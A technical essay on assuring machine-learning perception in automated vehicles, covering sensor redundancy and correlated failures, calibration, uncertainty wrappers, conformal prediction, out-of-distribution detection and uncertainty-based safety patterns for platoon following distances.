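BMW relied on this kind of reasoning for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* with a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one, so it still responds correctly if a single sensor misses a pedestrian or detects one who isn't there.

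In their example, the sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. To allow for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete system from outside would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the two-out-of-three design cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100. The reduction grows as the target becomes stricter. For a failure probability of 0.0000005, which appears elsewhere in the BMW paper, an outside test needs about 2 million encounters without a failure. By the same formulas, the two-out-of-three design would need about 2,450 encounters if none of the three sensors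 ever missed, roughly 800 times fewer.

Werling and colleagues chose these numbers to explain the method, and they assume that the sensors fail independently because they work on different physical principles. BMW did not measure this saving on the road.

The vote's failure rate depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each sensor misses 2,000 pedestrians in a million (p = 0.002), and a share s of those misses comes from a cause that makes all three sensors miss at once. The vote then fails with a probability of about sp + 3((1 − s)p)².

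| Share of misses with a shared cause | Pedestrians missed by the vote, per million | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 167 times |
| 1% | 32 | 63 times |
| 5% | 111 | 18 times |
| 20% | 408 | 5 times |

The tests could easily fail to reveal the problem. At a share of 5%, there is about a 90% chance that two sensors never miss the same pedestrian in a trial of 1,000 encounters, so they would appear to be independent. BMW's formula requires about 100,000 encounters without a shared failure to estimate the probability of one at one in 100,000, which is as much data as the design was supposed to save. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore hold that no feasible test can validate independence, although tests can justify modest confidence in it.

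Experience with software gives reason to expect shared failures. Researchers showed in the 1980s that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone (recounted in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, 2026). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) found that neural networks used as redundant classifiers also made correlated errors, and that the combined system performed far worse than the theory for independent classifiers predicted.

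BMW's engineers train the radar, lidar and camera channels on separate data and check the shared training tools for errors. Werling and colleagues also warn that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object, because the algorithms sometimes struggle to separate it from the background. After the simple example, they model such dependencies between sensors explicitly and simulate the results. In a simulated case with a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the estimated rate of severe injury was about seven times the limit for the whole system, partly because all three sensors detected the vehicle later when the car was travelling faster. To reduce the rate, the engineers limited how much faster the car could travel than the traffic in the next lane.

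An assessor learns little from the number of sensors. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that manufacturers can set separate test targets for each channel, but must either document why they consider the channels independent or include the dependence in their statistics. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, want correlation estimates to come from experiments where possible.

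A car can also compare its channels while driving and treat disagreement as a warning. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes such a monitor, which its developers evaluated in a laboratory. This approach should work better for some shared causes of error than for others. Rain tends to produce inconsistent errors, so the channels disagree. An object missing from every channel's training data may produce the same error in all of them, in which case the monitor gives no warning.

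A simple guard avoids part of this problem. Suppose tests show that the model fails dangerously in one demand out of 1,000, and an assessor is 99% confident that the guard has no fault that matters. Even if a faulty guard failed every time the model did, the probability of both failing would be at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This calculation relies partly on the model's test results, but it needs no assumption about how the two components' failures are correlated. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect". Their view of neural networks implies that nobody could be that confident in a second network, so the calculation applies only where a conventionally engineered guard can detect the hazard.

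## Estimating the uncertainty of each output

A simple guard can't catch a 60 sign read as 80, so the rest of the car needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong. Engineers can take this estimate from the model itself or compute it outside the model, based on the conditions in which the camera took the picture.

### Class scores and calibration

The cheapest estimate is the score the model already computes. For the dusk sign, this was 0.55 for 80, which looks like a 45% chance of error. To find out whether it means that, engineers group a large number of outputs by score and count how many in each group were right. Suppose the recogniser gives 600 answers with scores near 0.95 and 400 with scores near 0.70. If 540 of the 600 are right, the true rate is 90% and those scores are five points too high. If 280 of the 400 are right, the scores of 0.70 are accurate. The expected calibration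 error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.03

A low ECE does not make the scores useful. A recogniser that is right 92% of the time and scores every answer 0.92 has an ECE of zero, but it gives a clean sign and a dirty one the same score.

Raw scores are weak evidence because training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 on pictures the model has already seen, without ensuring that a score of 0.95 corresponds to a 95% success rate on new pictures. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that such scores tend to be overconfident.

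Newer models can instead give scores that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. The recent ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, because its scores were too low. The older Vision Transformer was right less often, at 81.8%, but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. An assessor who sees a score of 0.80 therefore can't assume that it is too high. Results from web photographs also may not carry over to other uses. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the models' age.

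Engineers can correct the scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a constant T before applying softmax. The dusk sign had raw scores of 3.0, 2.7 and 0.6, which gave 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. With T = 2, the same raw scores give 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, and with T = 0.5 they give 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled pictures from outside the training data. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the driver still sees 80.

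In the ImageNet tests, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. But it adjusts every score with the same single number, so it can't correct a recogniser that is overconfident in rain and underconfident in sunshine.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A single score also combines ambiguity and ignorance, which an ensemble can help to separate. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and average their scores. For a sign half covered in snow, every network might assign 0.5 each to "30" and "80". For an unfamiliar design, one network might assign 0.95 to "30" while another assigns 0.95 to "80". The averages are similar, but the networks disagree about the unfamiliar design, which suggests ignorance.

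*JUCAL* (2026) treats ensembles as a standard method but notes that they are not inherently well calibrated. One reason is that averaging makes the scores less extreme and the answers more accurate, so an average of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident.

A related approach, the Bayesian neural network, has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and averages its predictions over them. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) describes such networks as hard to train and computationally demanding to run. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. It runs one network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. It can still be overconfident, and ensembles usually do better on unfamiliar data.

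Running five networks on every image takes about five times the computing. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) avoids this for traffic signs by giving each successive image of a sign to a different network and combining the answers. This kept the benefits of an ensemble while using only about as much computing as one network. BatchEnsemble saves computing by sharing most of the weights among its members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that it behaves more like one network than several, so agreement among its members is poor evidence that they are right.

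More complex methods do not always perform better. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* reports that, for an object detector under changed conditions, taking 1 minus the confidence score outperformed ensembles, dropout and a more specialised method, and ran faster than any of them. A more basic problem for a safety case is that neither ensembles nor Bayesian networks come with a statistical guarantee, as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* points out.

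### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019) moved the estimate outside the model in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, treats the recogniser as a black box and estimates its uncertainty from the conditions in which it operates.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines uncertainty cautiously. Certainty is a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, and engineers can justify this bound at a stated confidence level from what they currently know. Uncertainty is 1 minus that bound. An uncertainty of 100% therefore means that nobody has grounds for trusting the output, whereas a failure probability of 100% would mean that the output is definitely wrong.

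To build a wrapper for the sign recogniser, engineers first list quality factors, the conditions that could make a picture hard to read. The time-series wrapper used nine: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. A car can measure some of these directly, for example with a rain sensor, and estimate others with a second model.

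An algorithm then grows a decision tree from labelled pictures. At each branch it chooses the question about a quality factor, such as whether it is raining harder than 2 mm per hour, that best separates the recogniser's correct answers from its wrong ones. Every picture ends up in one leaf, for instance "light rain, daylight, clean lens". In the time-series study, the tree could be up to eight questions deep. An expert can read a tree like this and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

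Next, the engineers run the recogniser on held-out pictures that represent the intended use, and count its errors in each leaf. These pictures must not be used to grow the tree. The counts then give an unbiased estimate of each leaf's error rate, even if the tree groups pictures badly. From each count, the engineers calculate an upper bound on the error rate at their chosen confidence level, and use this bound as the leaf's uncertainty.

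All of this applies only within the conditions that the held-out pictures represent, so the wrapper also includes a scope check. It might compare the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany, or compare current images with the development data. The result is a probability s that the car is outside its intended scope. If q is the leaf's bound, and every answer outside the scope again counts as wrong, the combined uncertainty is:

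u = s + (1 − s) × q

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel show a wrapper's estimates at 99.99% confidence for three situations in which the recogniser reports a limit of 50. On a dry road in Mannheim, the uncertainty is below 0.2%, and in rain of 7 mm per hour there, it is below 1.7%. In dry weather in New York, the wrapper can only give a bound of 100% because the car is outside the scope. By the formula above, even a 1% chance that the car had left Germany would raise the figure for the dry road in Mannheim from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

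### What one leaf can support

Suppose that n held-out pictures fall into a leaf and the recogniser gets all of them right. The bound u at confidence level C then satisfies (1 − u)^n = 1 − C, the same formula as for failure-free tests of a whole system. For 1,000 pictures and 99.9% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7%

With 200 error-free pictures, the minimum for a leaf in the time-series study, the bound is 3.4%. If the recogniser gets 10 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, the observed error rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.4%. The estimate therefore reflects how little data there is as well as the observed errors, so a rare condition with few pictures gets a high uncertainty even if the recogniser handles it perfectly.

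This caution is valuable, but it means that very low bounds require a great deal of data. A bound of one in a million at the same confidence needs about 6.9 million pictures without an error, and a tree with 50 leaves needs that many in each leaf, or 345 million in all. The German traffic-sign dataset that the time-series study used contains 39,209 pictures. As with failure-free driving, the recogniser's true error rate would also have to be far below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing.

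The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, which assessors could easily miss. In a tree with 100 leaves, each with a bound at 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be close to 10%.

A wrapper alone can't support the claim that a demanding integrity level requires. It can realistically support bounds of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand for a single output. The remaining risk reduction has to come from elsewhere, such as a guard, a second sensor, or a car that drives cautiously enough when uncertainty is high that most errors do no harm.

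### Comparing estimates from inside and outside the model

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs argued for this separation in *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, they compared wrappers with ensembles under realistic constraints, such as limited training data, and concluded that wrappers were especially useful there. They were testing their own method, but the principle is sound because whoever checks the estimate no longer has to understand the network that produced the answer.

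Researchers usually compare estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). An estimate of 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The score improves with both calibration and the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones. For safety, the most important part of the score is overconfidence, which covers only the cases where the estimate was lower than the true error rate.

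The time-series study used both measures on sequences of ten pictures of each sign. The recogniser got 7.89% of single pictures wrong. A majority vote over the pictures so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. The harder problem was how to combine the uncertainties:

| How the uncertainties combine | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single pictures, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
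| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Errors on pictures of the same sign are not independent, so their uncertainties cannot be multiplied to turn, for example, 10% on each of three pictures into 0.1% overall. The time-series wrapper instead feeds the history into its decision tree, including how many of the earlier answers agree with the current vote and how certain they were. The tree can then learn from data how much weight to give that agreement.

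With this method, the wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases. More calibration pictures would barely lower that bound, because the set already held about 110,000. If two thirds of them fell into the lowest-uncertainty group, as in testing, the bound implies roughly 450 errors there. A more accurate recogniser would lower the bound, as would a quality factor that separated out those errors. The 99.9% confidence is probably somewhat optimistic, because the pictures came from only 392 approaches to a sign, each repeated with 28 simulated settings of weather and other conditions.

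A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can also jump after a small change in the input. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall into one leaf and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres into another, with a very different uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes, with about 400,000 cases for calibration. The best, a random forest, improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, but raised overconfidence from less than 0.000001 to 0.059. The other four were worse on both measures, so an assessor should prefer the decision tree despite its jumps.

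Jöckel and colleagues built wrappers for flow cytometry, a medical task in which a machine passes blood cells one by one through laser beams and a model identifies each cell's type from the resulting light. They had samples from 100 donors, with about 65,000 measurements in each, and used 33 of the samples for calibration. The model that identifies lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, was wrong only about 0.5% of the time, so there was little error to explain. Better quality factors still reduced the Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00279.

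The clinician gets a range for the whole sample. Suppose the model labels 20,000 of 65,000 measurements as lymphocytes, with an average uncertainty of 0.5%, and the other 45,000 have an average uncertainty of 0.2%. Subtracting the 100 cells that may not be lymphocytes gives the lower limit, and adding the 90 that the model may have missed gives the upper limit. The share of lymphocytes is therefore between 30.6% and 30.9%. The clinician can compare that range with the threshold for a diagnosis, which is hard to do with 65,000 separate scores.

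### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with an uncertainty. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the general method. Engineers choose a rule that can produce larger or smaller sets. They then use held-out pictures to find the smallest setting at which the sets contain the right answer often enough, with a slight correction for the limited number of pictures.

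Suppose the sign recogniser's engineers have 999 labelled pictures and want sets that contain the correct limit 95% of the time. For each picture, they calculate 1 minus the score of the correct limit, which is large when the model did badly. They sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. If that value is 0.65, every future set contains all the limits that score at least 0.35. The dusk sign, with 0.55 for 80 and 0.40 for 60, gets the set {80, 60}. A clean sign with 0.99 for 80 gets {80}.

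The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any model, however badly calibrated its scores are. Poor scores only make the sets larger. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), it requires only that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

But the guarantee is about average coverage, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls marginal coverage. Suppose it rains on 10% of a car's journeys, and the sets contain the right limit 99% of the time in dry weather but 59% of the time in rain. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, which meets the guarantee even though coverage in rain is far lower. Sets with only one member may also be wrong more or less often than average, so the set {80} doesn't mean that 80 has a 95% chance of being right. No method can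 guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, but it is difficult to get enough data for each one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies this approach for a camera detector, setting a confidence threshold for each kind of weather and bounding the expected share of missed objects. Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 real pictures. With that many calibration pictures, a standard conformal method can't guarantee an error rate below about 1%. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take at least 999,999 pictures, and with fewer the method has to include every speed limit in its prediction set.

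*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods with each other and with an in-model baseline. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. Combining the two gave the best sets, whose size adapted most closely to the difficulty of each case and whose coverage held up best across different conditions. The choice of method should probably depend on how the system uses the output. A speed controller that has to use one speed limit can use the wrapper's bound, while a system that can consider both 60 and 80 may do better with a set.

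### Estimates under changed conditions

Wrappers, conformal sets and temperature scaling all depend on held-out data that resembles future use. Several recent studies have measured how calibration changes when use differs from that data.

Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures in 19 ways, at five levels of severity. The older models became more overconfident as the pictures got worse. The newer models were underconfident on clean pictures, so their calibration improved at first as their accuracy fell closer to their scores. Recalibrating them on clean pictures raised their scores, which were then too high on badly corrupted pictures. For the newer model EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with the unscaled scores.

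Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real changes instead, such as new hospital scanners, different laboratory stains and other countries. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Using ensembles and starting from a large pretrained model each improved calibration under both the old and the new conditions. For single models, adding a few irrelevant pictures, such as close-ups of textures, to the calibration data also helped. Methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than simple ones.

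They also found that improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones. A maker may have to choose between accurate scores under the original conditions and tolerable scores under changed ones, and the safety case should state which it chose.

A good result on clean data helps little in choosing a model for bad conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite pictures. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under moderate to heavy cloud, with an ECE of 0.09 at the third level of severity, but ranked in the middle under motion blur. Although satellite pictures differ from road scenes, cars face similar problems, and there is less data to study them. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets developers commonly use for training.

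### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The obvious defence is to detect when conditions have changed and stop trusting the estimate. A GPS check can detect a change of country but misses many other changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car that takes a tunnel under a river because its usual bridge is closed. The car is still in the right city, but its camera images are very different from usual.

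Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) explains SafeML, a monitor that statistically compares recent images with the training data. Suppose 10% of the training images and 60% of tonight's images are darker than some level. The gap between the two proportions is 0.5, and the largest such gap over all levels is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a standard measure. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the car can disregard the recogniser's output. In trials on images of traffic signs and people, every distance measure was clearly higher for images corrupted with artificial noise, blur, fog and snow.

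The method needs a batch of images, so it detects a change in the weather better than a single unusual sign. The distance is also not a probability of error, because images may differ from the training data without affecting the recogniser, or differ only slightly in a way that badly reduces its accuracy. A follow-up post by Fraunhofer IESE extends the method to estimate uncertainty from the distance.

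Other detectors judge single images, and their results vary widely. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested whether detectors could recognise images of Indian roads as unfamiliar when Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, was treated as familiar. Each detector's threshold was set so that it sorted 95% of one kind of image correctly, and its score was the share of the other kind that it sorted wrongly. Two fairly simple statistical methods scored 0.79% and 0.85%, while two methods known for detecting novel objects scored 93.96% and 99.67%. Given one image of each kind, the worst detector rated the European one as less familiar about nine times out of ten, which is worse than guessing. A detector that can spot a bear on the road may therefore be useless for recognising that the road is in another country, so developers who claim "out-of-distribution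 detection" in a safety case have to specify which changes they tested.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason to distrust detectors that rely on the model's own features or scores. Designers want a recogniser to give the same answer in rain as in sunshine, so they train it to ignore rain. The better this training works, the less evidence of rain remains in the features for a detector to find, which is a reason to measure rain with a rain sensor instead. Training the model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs also often made it perform worse on mildly changed inputs.

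When conditions change during a journey, it also matters how quickly the monitor responds. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a monitor that accumulates signs that a model's predictions of other cars' paths are getting worse. With an exact description of the change in advance, the monitor took an average of 8.2 time steps to detect it. With no description, it took 12.4, and the chance that it ranked a changed case above a normal one fell from 0.95 to 0.895. False alarms stayed stable. The slower figure is more relevant to real roads, where changes are seldom described in advance.

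In the flow cytometry study, all 100 donors were healthy. The wrappers had no scope check because every sample came from the intended scope, which was reasonable for a demonstration. In a hospital, many samples would come from patients whose blood differs from that of healthy donors, and the calibration data would not support the narrow range in the example above.

### Missing factors and shared errors

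An estimate can also fail within its scope. Suppose the wrapper has no quality factor for stickers on signs. In the leaf for dry weather and daylight, 1% of signs have stickers, and the recogniser misreads 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The average error rate is about 0.4%. With enough data, the wrapper's bound will be a little above that, which is correct for the leaf as a whole but about 75 times too low for a sign with a sticker. If stickers spread to 5% of signs, the leaf's error rate rises to 1.6% and the bound is wrong even on average, although neither the weather nor the GPS position has changed.

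Engineers cannot identify the missing factor from the held-out total, but they can look for it by examining the errors in the leaves with the lowest uncertainty. The 450 or so in the traffic-sign study would be a good place to start.

The model and its estimator may also share a cause of error. If a second network detects rain from the same camera image, a film of grease on the lens can mislead both, and the wrapper will assign a blurred sign the same low uncertainty as a sign seen on a dry day. Wrong labels can also hide errors from the held-out count, as they can in a test of the whole system. The time-series wrapper has a further weakness because it lowers its uncertainty estimate when pictures agree. If a sticker makes a 60 look like an 80 from every distance, all ten pictures agree, and the wrapper reports a lower uncertainty for the tenth than for the first.

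## How a system acts on an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate makes a vehicle safer only if some other part of the vehicle behaves differently because of it. Groß and colleagues describe four architectural patterns for doing this. In each, a checking step sits between the ML component and the software that makes driving decisions. This step passes on a value only if the value is unlikely enough to be wrong in the dangerous direction.

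Their example is a platoon, in which one vehicle follows another closely and must be able to stop if the leader brakes hard. When both travel at speed v, the safe distance is roughly:

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2gμ)

The follower covers vρ during its reaction time ρ, and then v²/(2b) while braking at a rate b. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which depends on gravity g (9.81 m/s²) and on μ, the friction between the leader's tyres and the road. The full formula also accounts for the follower accelerating while it reacts and for the limits of the leader's brakes.

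An ML component estimates the friction coefficient μ, and an estimate that is too low is dangerous. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the component estimates 0.5 when the true friction is 0.8, the follower expects the leader to need 41 metres to stop. The leader needs only 25, so the gap is about 15 metres too short. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap longer than necessary. The uncertainty of a friction estimate is therefore the probability that the true friction is higher, and the safe default is the highest friction the leader could meet, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

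### The four patterns

Suppose the component predicts a friction of 0.64 on a wet road, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.04. It adds a fixed margin of 0.18 and outputs 0.82. The probability that the true friction exceeds 0.82 is about 3.4 in a million.

An uncertainty supervisor compares this probability with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the supervisor rejects 0.82 and substitutes 1.1. An adaptive supervisor sets the threshold according to the situation. Groß and colleagues accept an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) while a driver is supervising and 10⁻⁶ otherwise, so the adaptive supervisor would accept 0.82 in the first case.

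A safety margin selector needs the component to provide an uncertainty for every possible friction value. It picks the lowest value whose uncertainty is within a threshold. An adaptive margin selector does the same with a threshold that depends on the situation.

| Pattern | What goes in | What it compares | What comes out on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | One value and its uncertainty | The uncertainty with a fixed threshold | 1.1 (the default) |
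| Adaptive supervisor | The same, plus the situation | The uncertainty with a threshold for that situation | 0.82 with a driver supervising |
| Safety margin selector | An uncertainty for every possible value | Each uncertainty with a fixed threshold | 0.83 |
| Adaptive margin selector | The same, plus the situation | Each uncertainty with a threshold for that situation | 0.81 with a driver supervising |

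At 20 m/s, using 0.83 instead of 1.1 shortens the required gap by about 6 metres. The fixed supervisor gets none of that reduction because the reported value narrowly missed the threshold. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), which covers planning when a system can't observe its state directly, also found a threshold-based method sensitive to the choice of threshold. Its alternative gradually gives the perception model's output less weight as uncertainty rises, and ignores the output when uncertainty exceeds 0.5.

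The checking step is easy to assure because it only compares numbers. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes an established aviation design in which a simple monitor meets the most demanding assurance level, DAL A, while the complex function it monitors meets only DAL C. An uncertainty supervisor resembles such a monitor, but one of the numbers it compares comes from an estimator built from data, so that estimator would also have to meet the demanding level.

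### The simulated distances

Groß and colleagues simulated established platoons at 60 to 80 km/h, with a driver supervising half the time. They weighted dry weather at 300 days a year, light rain at 100, snow at 60, and heavy or freezing rain at 5. These add up to 465 days, so they make sense only as relative weights. The friction errors followed a normal distribution cut off at 0.1 and 1.1, with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.02 on the best roads to 0.075 on ice.

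| Source of the friction value | Average safe distance, 0.1 s reaction | Average safe distance, 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, always 1.1 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| ML estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

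The adaptive margin selector saves about 4.3 metres over the worst-case distance at either reaction time. That is a 29% saving for the fast controller but only 13% with a 0.8-second reaction time, because better knowledge of friction doesn't shorten the distance covered while reacting. The plain supervisor saves about 2 metres over the worst case, and passing on the whole distribution saves about 2 more. Adapting the margin selector's threshold saves only another 0.27 metres.

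An estimate from an inaccurate component may be no more useful than assuming the worst case. With a true friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case, because the margin needed to meet the threshold raised the value to the 1.1 limit.

The simulation used random numbers for the ML component's errors instead of running a real component, and the checking step was given their exact distribution. Groß and colleagues also assumed that every other quantity was either measured perfectly or set to its worst case. In a real platoon, the follower's grip is also uncertain, and the dangerous error is to overestimate it.

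### Whether an estimator could justify the thresholds

If errors follow a normal distribution, meeting a threshold of 10⁻⁵ takes a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations, and meeting 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.8, only half a standard deviation more. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation has more large errors and would require about 7.7 and 9.3. On the wet road above, a margin selector that assumed the Laplace distribution and used the stricter threshold would output 1.01 instead of 0.83, and most of the 6 metres would disappear.

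Groß and colleagues justify the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, since the sum of many small independent influences tends to be normally distributed. This argument is reasonable for typical errors but much weaker for one-in-a-million errors, which may well have a single large cause, such as a failed sensor or a patch of ice.

The assumption can fail badly for human driving. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, fitted uncertainty models to the paths of cars filmed by drones on German motorways. They made the task easier by testing only situations like those in the training data and giving the models each car's target lane. The normal distribution was roughly valid down to probabilities of about 0.01 but highly inaccurate below that, and mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better.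 The learned models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Friction errors may behave differently, but a maker would have to show this.

Engineers can count errors, as the uncertainty wrapper does, instead of assuming a distribution. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study was 0.72%, 720 times the looser of the two thresholds.

Friction is also much harder to label than a picture of a sign. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) explains that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction only when its tyres reach the limit of their grip, which rarely happens in normal driving. Ojala's method picks out moments of high slip from recorded drives and interpolates between them. Connected vehicles could share the results. The method outperformed common methods that estimate friction during the drive,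 but only in simulation.

Therefore, no estimator described so far could justifiably meet a threshold of 10⁻⁵, let alone 10⁻⁶. A supervisor with either threshold and a justified bound of 0.72% would reject every estimate, and the platoon would always keep the worst-case distance. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) includes these patterns in a wider scheme for adjusting behaviour to risk, but finds no way to get strong evidence that an ML component will always work as intended, and makes other, redundant channels responsible for safety.

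A maker could argue for a looser threshold, because a short gap causes harm only if the lead vehicle brakes at the limit of its grip. If that happened during one in 1,000 of the periods when the gap was too short, an uncertainty of 0.72% would give a combined probability of about 7 in a million. The safety case would then also need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, including evidence that hard braking is no more common when the friction estimate is wrong.

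### Successive estimates and shared budgets

The thresholds apply to a single estimate, but a vehicle makes many. At ten estimates a second, an uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ allows one dangerous estimate every 28 hours on average. An isolated error lasts a tenth of a second and hardly changes the gap. If errors instead come in runs a minute long, the uncertainty of each estimate is the same and a run occurs only about once every 17,000 hours, but a minute is long enough for the follower to close up to an unsafe distance.

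Groß and colleagues list both this dependence between successive estimates and dependence between different components as open problems. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, by some of the same researchers, later addressed the dependence between successive estimates for a single sign recogniser. It attributes this dependence to conditions that stay constant or change slowly, and so cause the same mistake repeatedly.

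When several inputs are uncertain, the designer can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them. Suppose the total is 10⁻⁶ and two inputs get half each. The probability that at least one is dangerously wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, so it stays within 10⁻⁶ however their errors are related.

A fixed budget for each input is also wasteful. If one input has an uncertainty of 0.01 in a million and the other 0.6 in a million, the total is well within the limit, but a supervisor would still replace the second input with its worst case because 0.6 exceeds its share of 0.5.

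Groß and colleagues suggest propagating the uncertainties instead. The software would calculate a distribution for the safe distance itself, and a single checking step would choose a distance from it. This uses the whole budget, but the calculation has to model how the errors are related. If it wrongly treats them as independent, the chosen distance may be too short.

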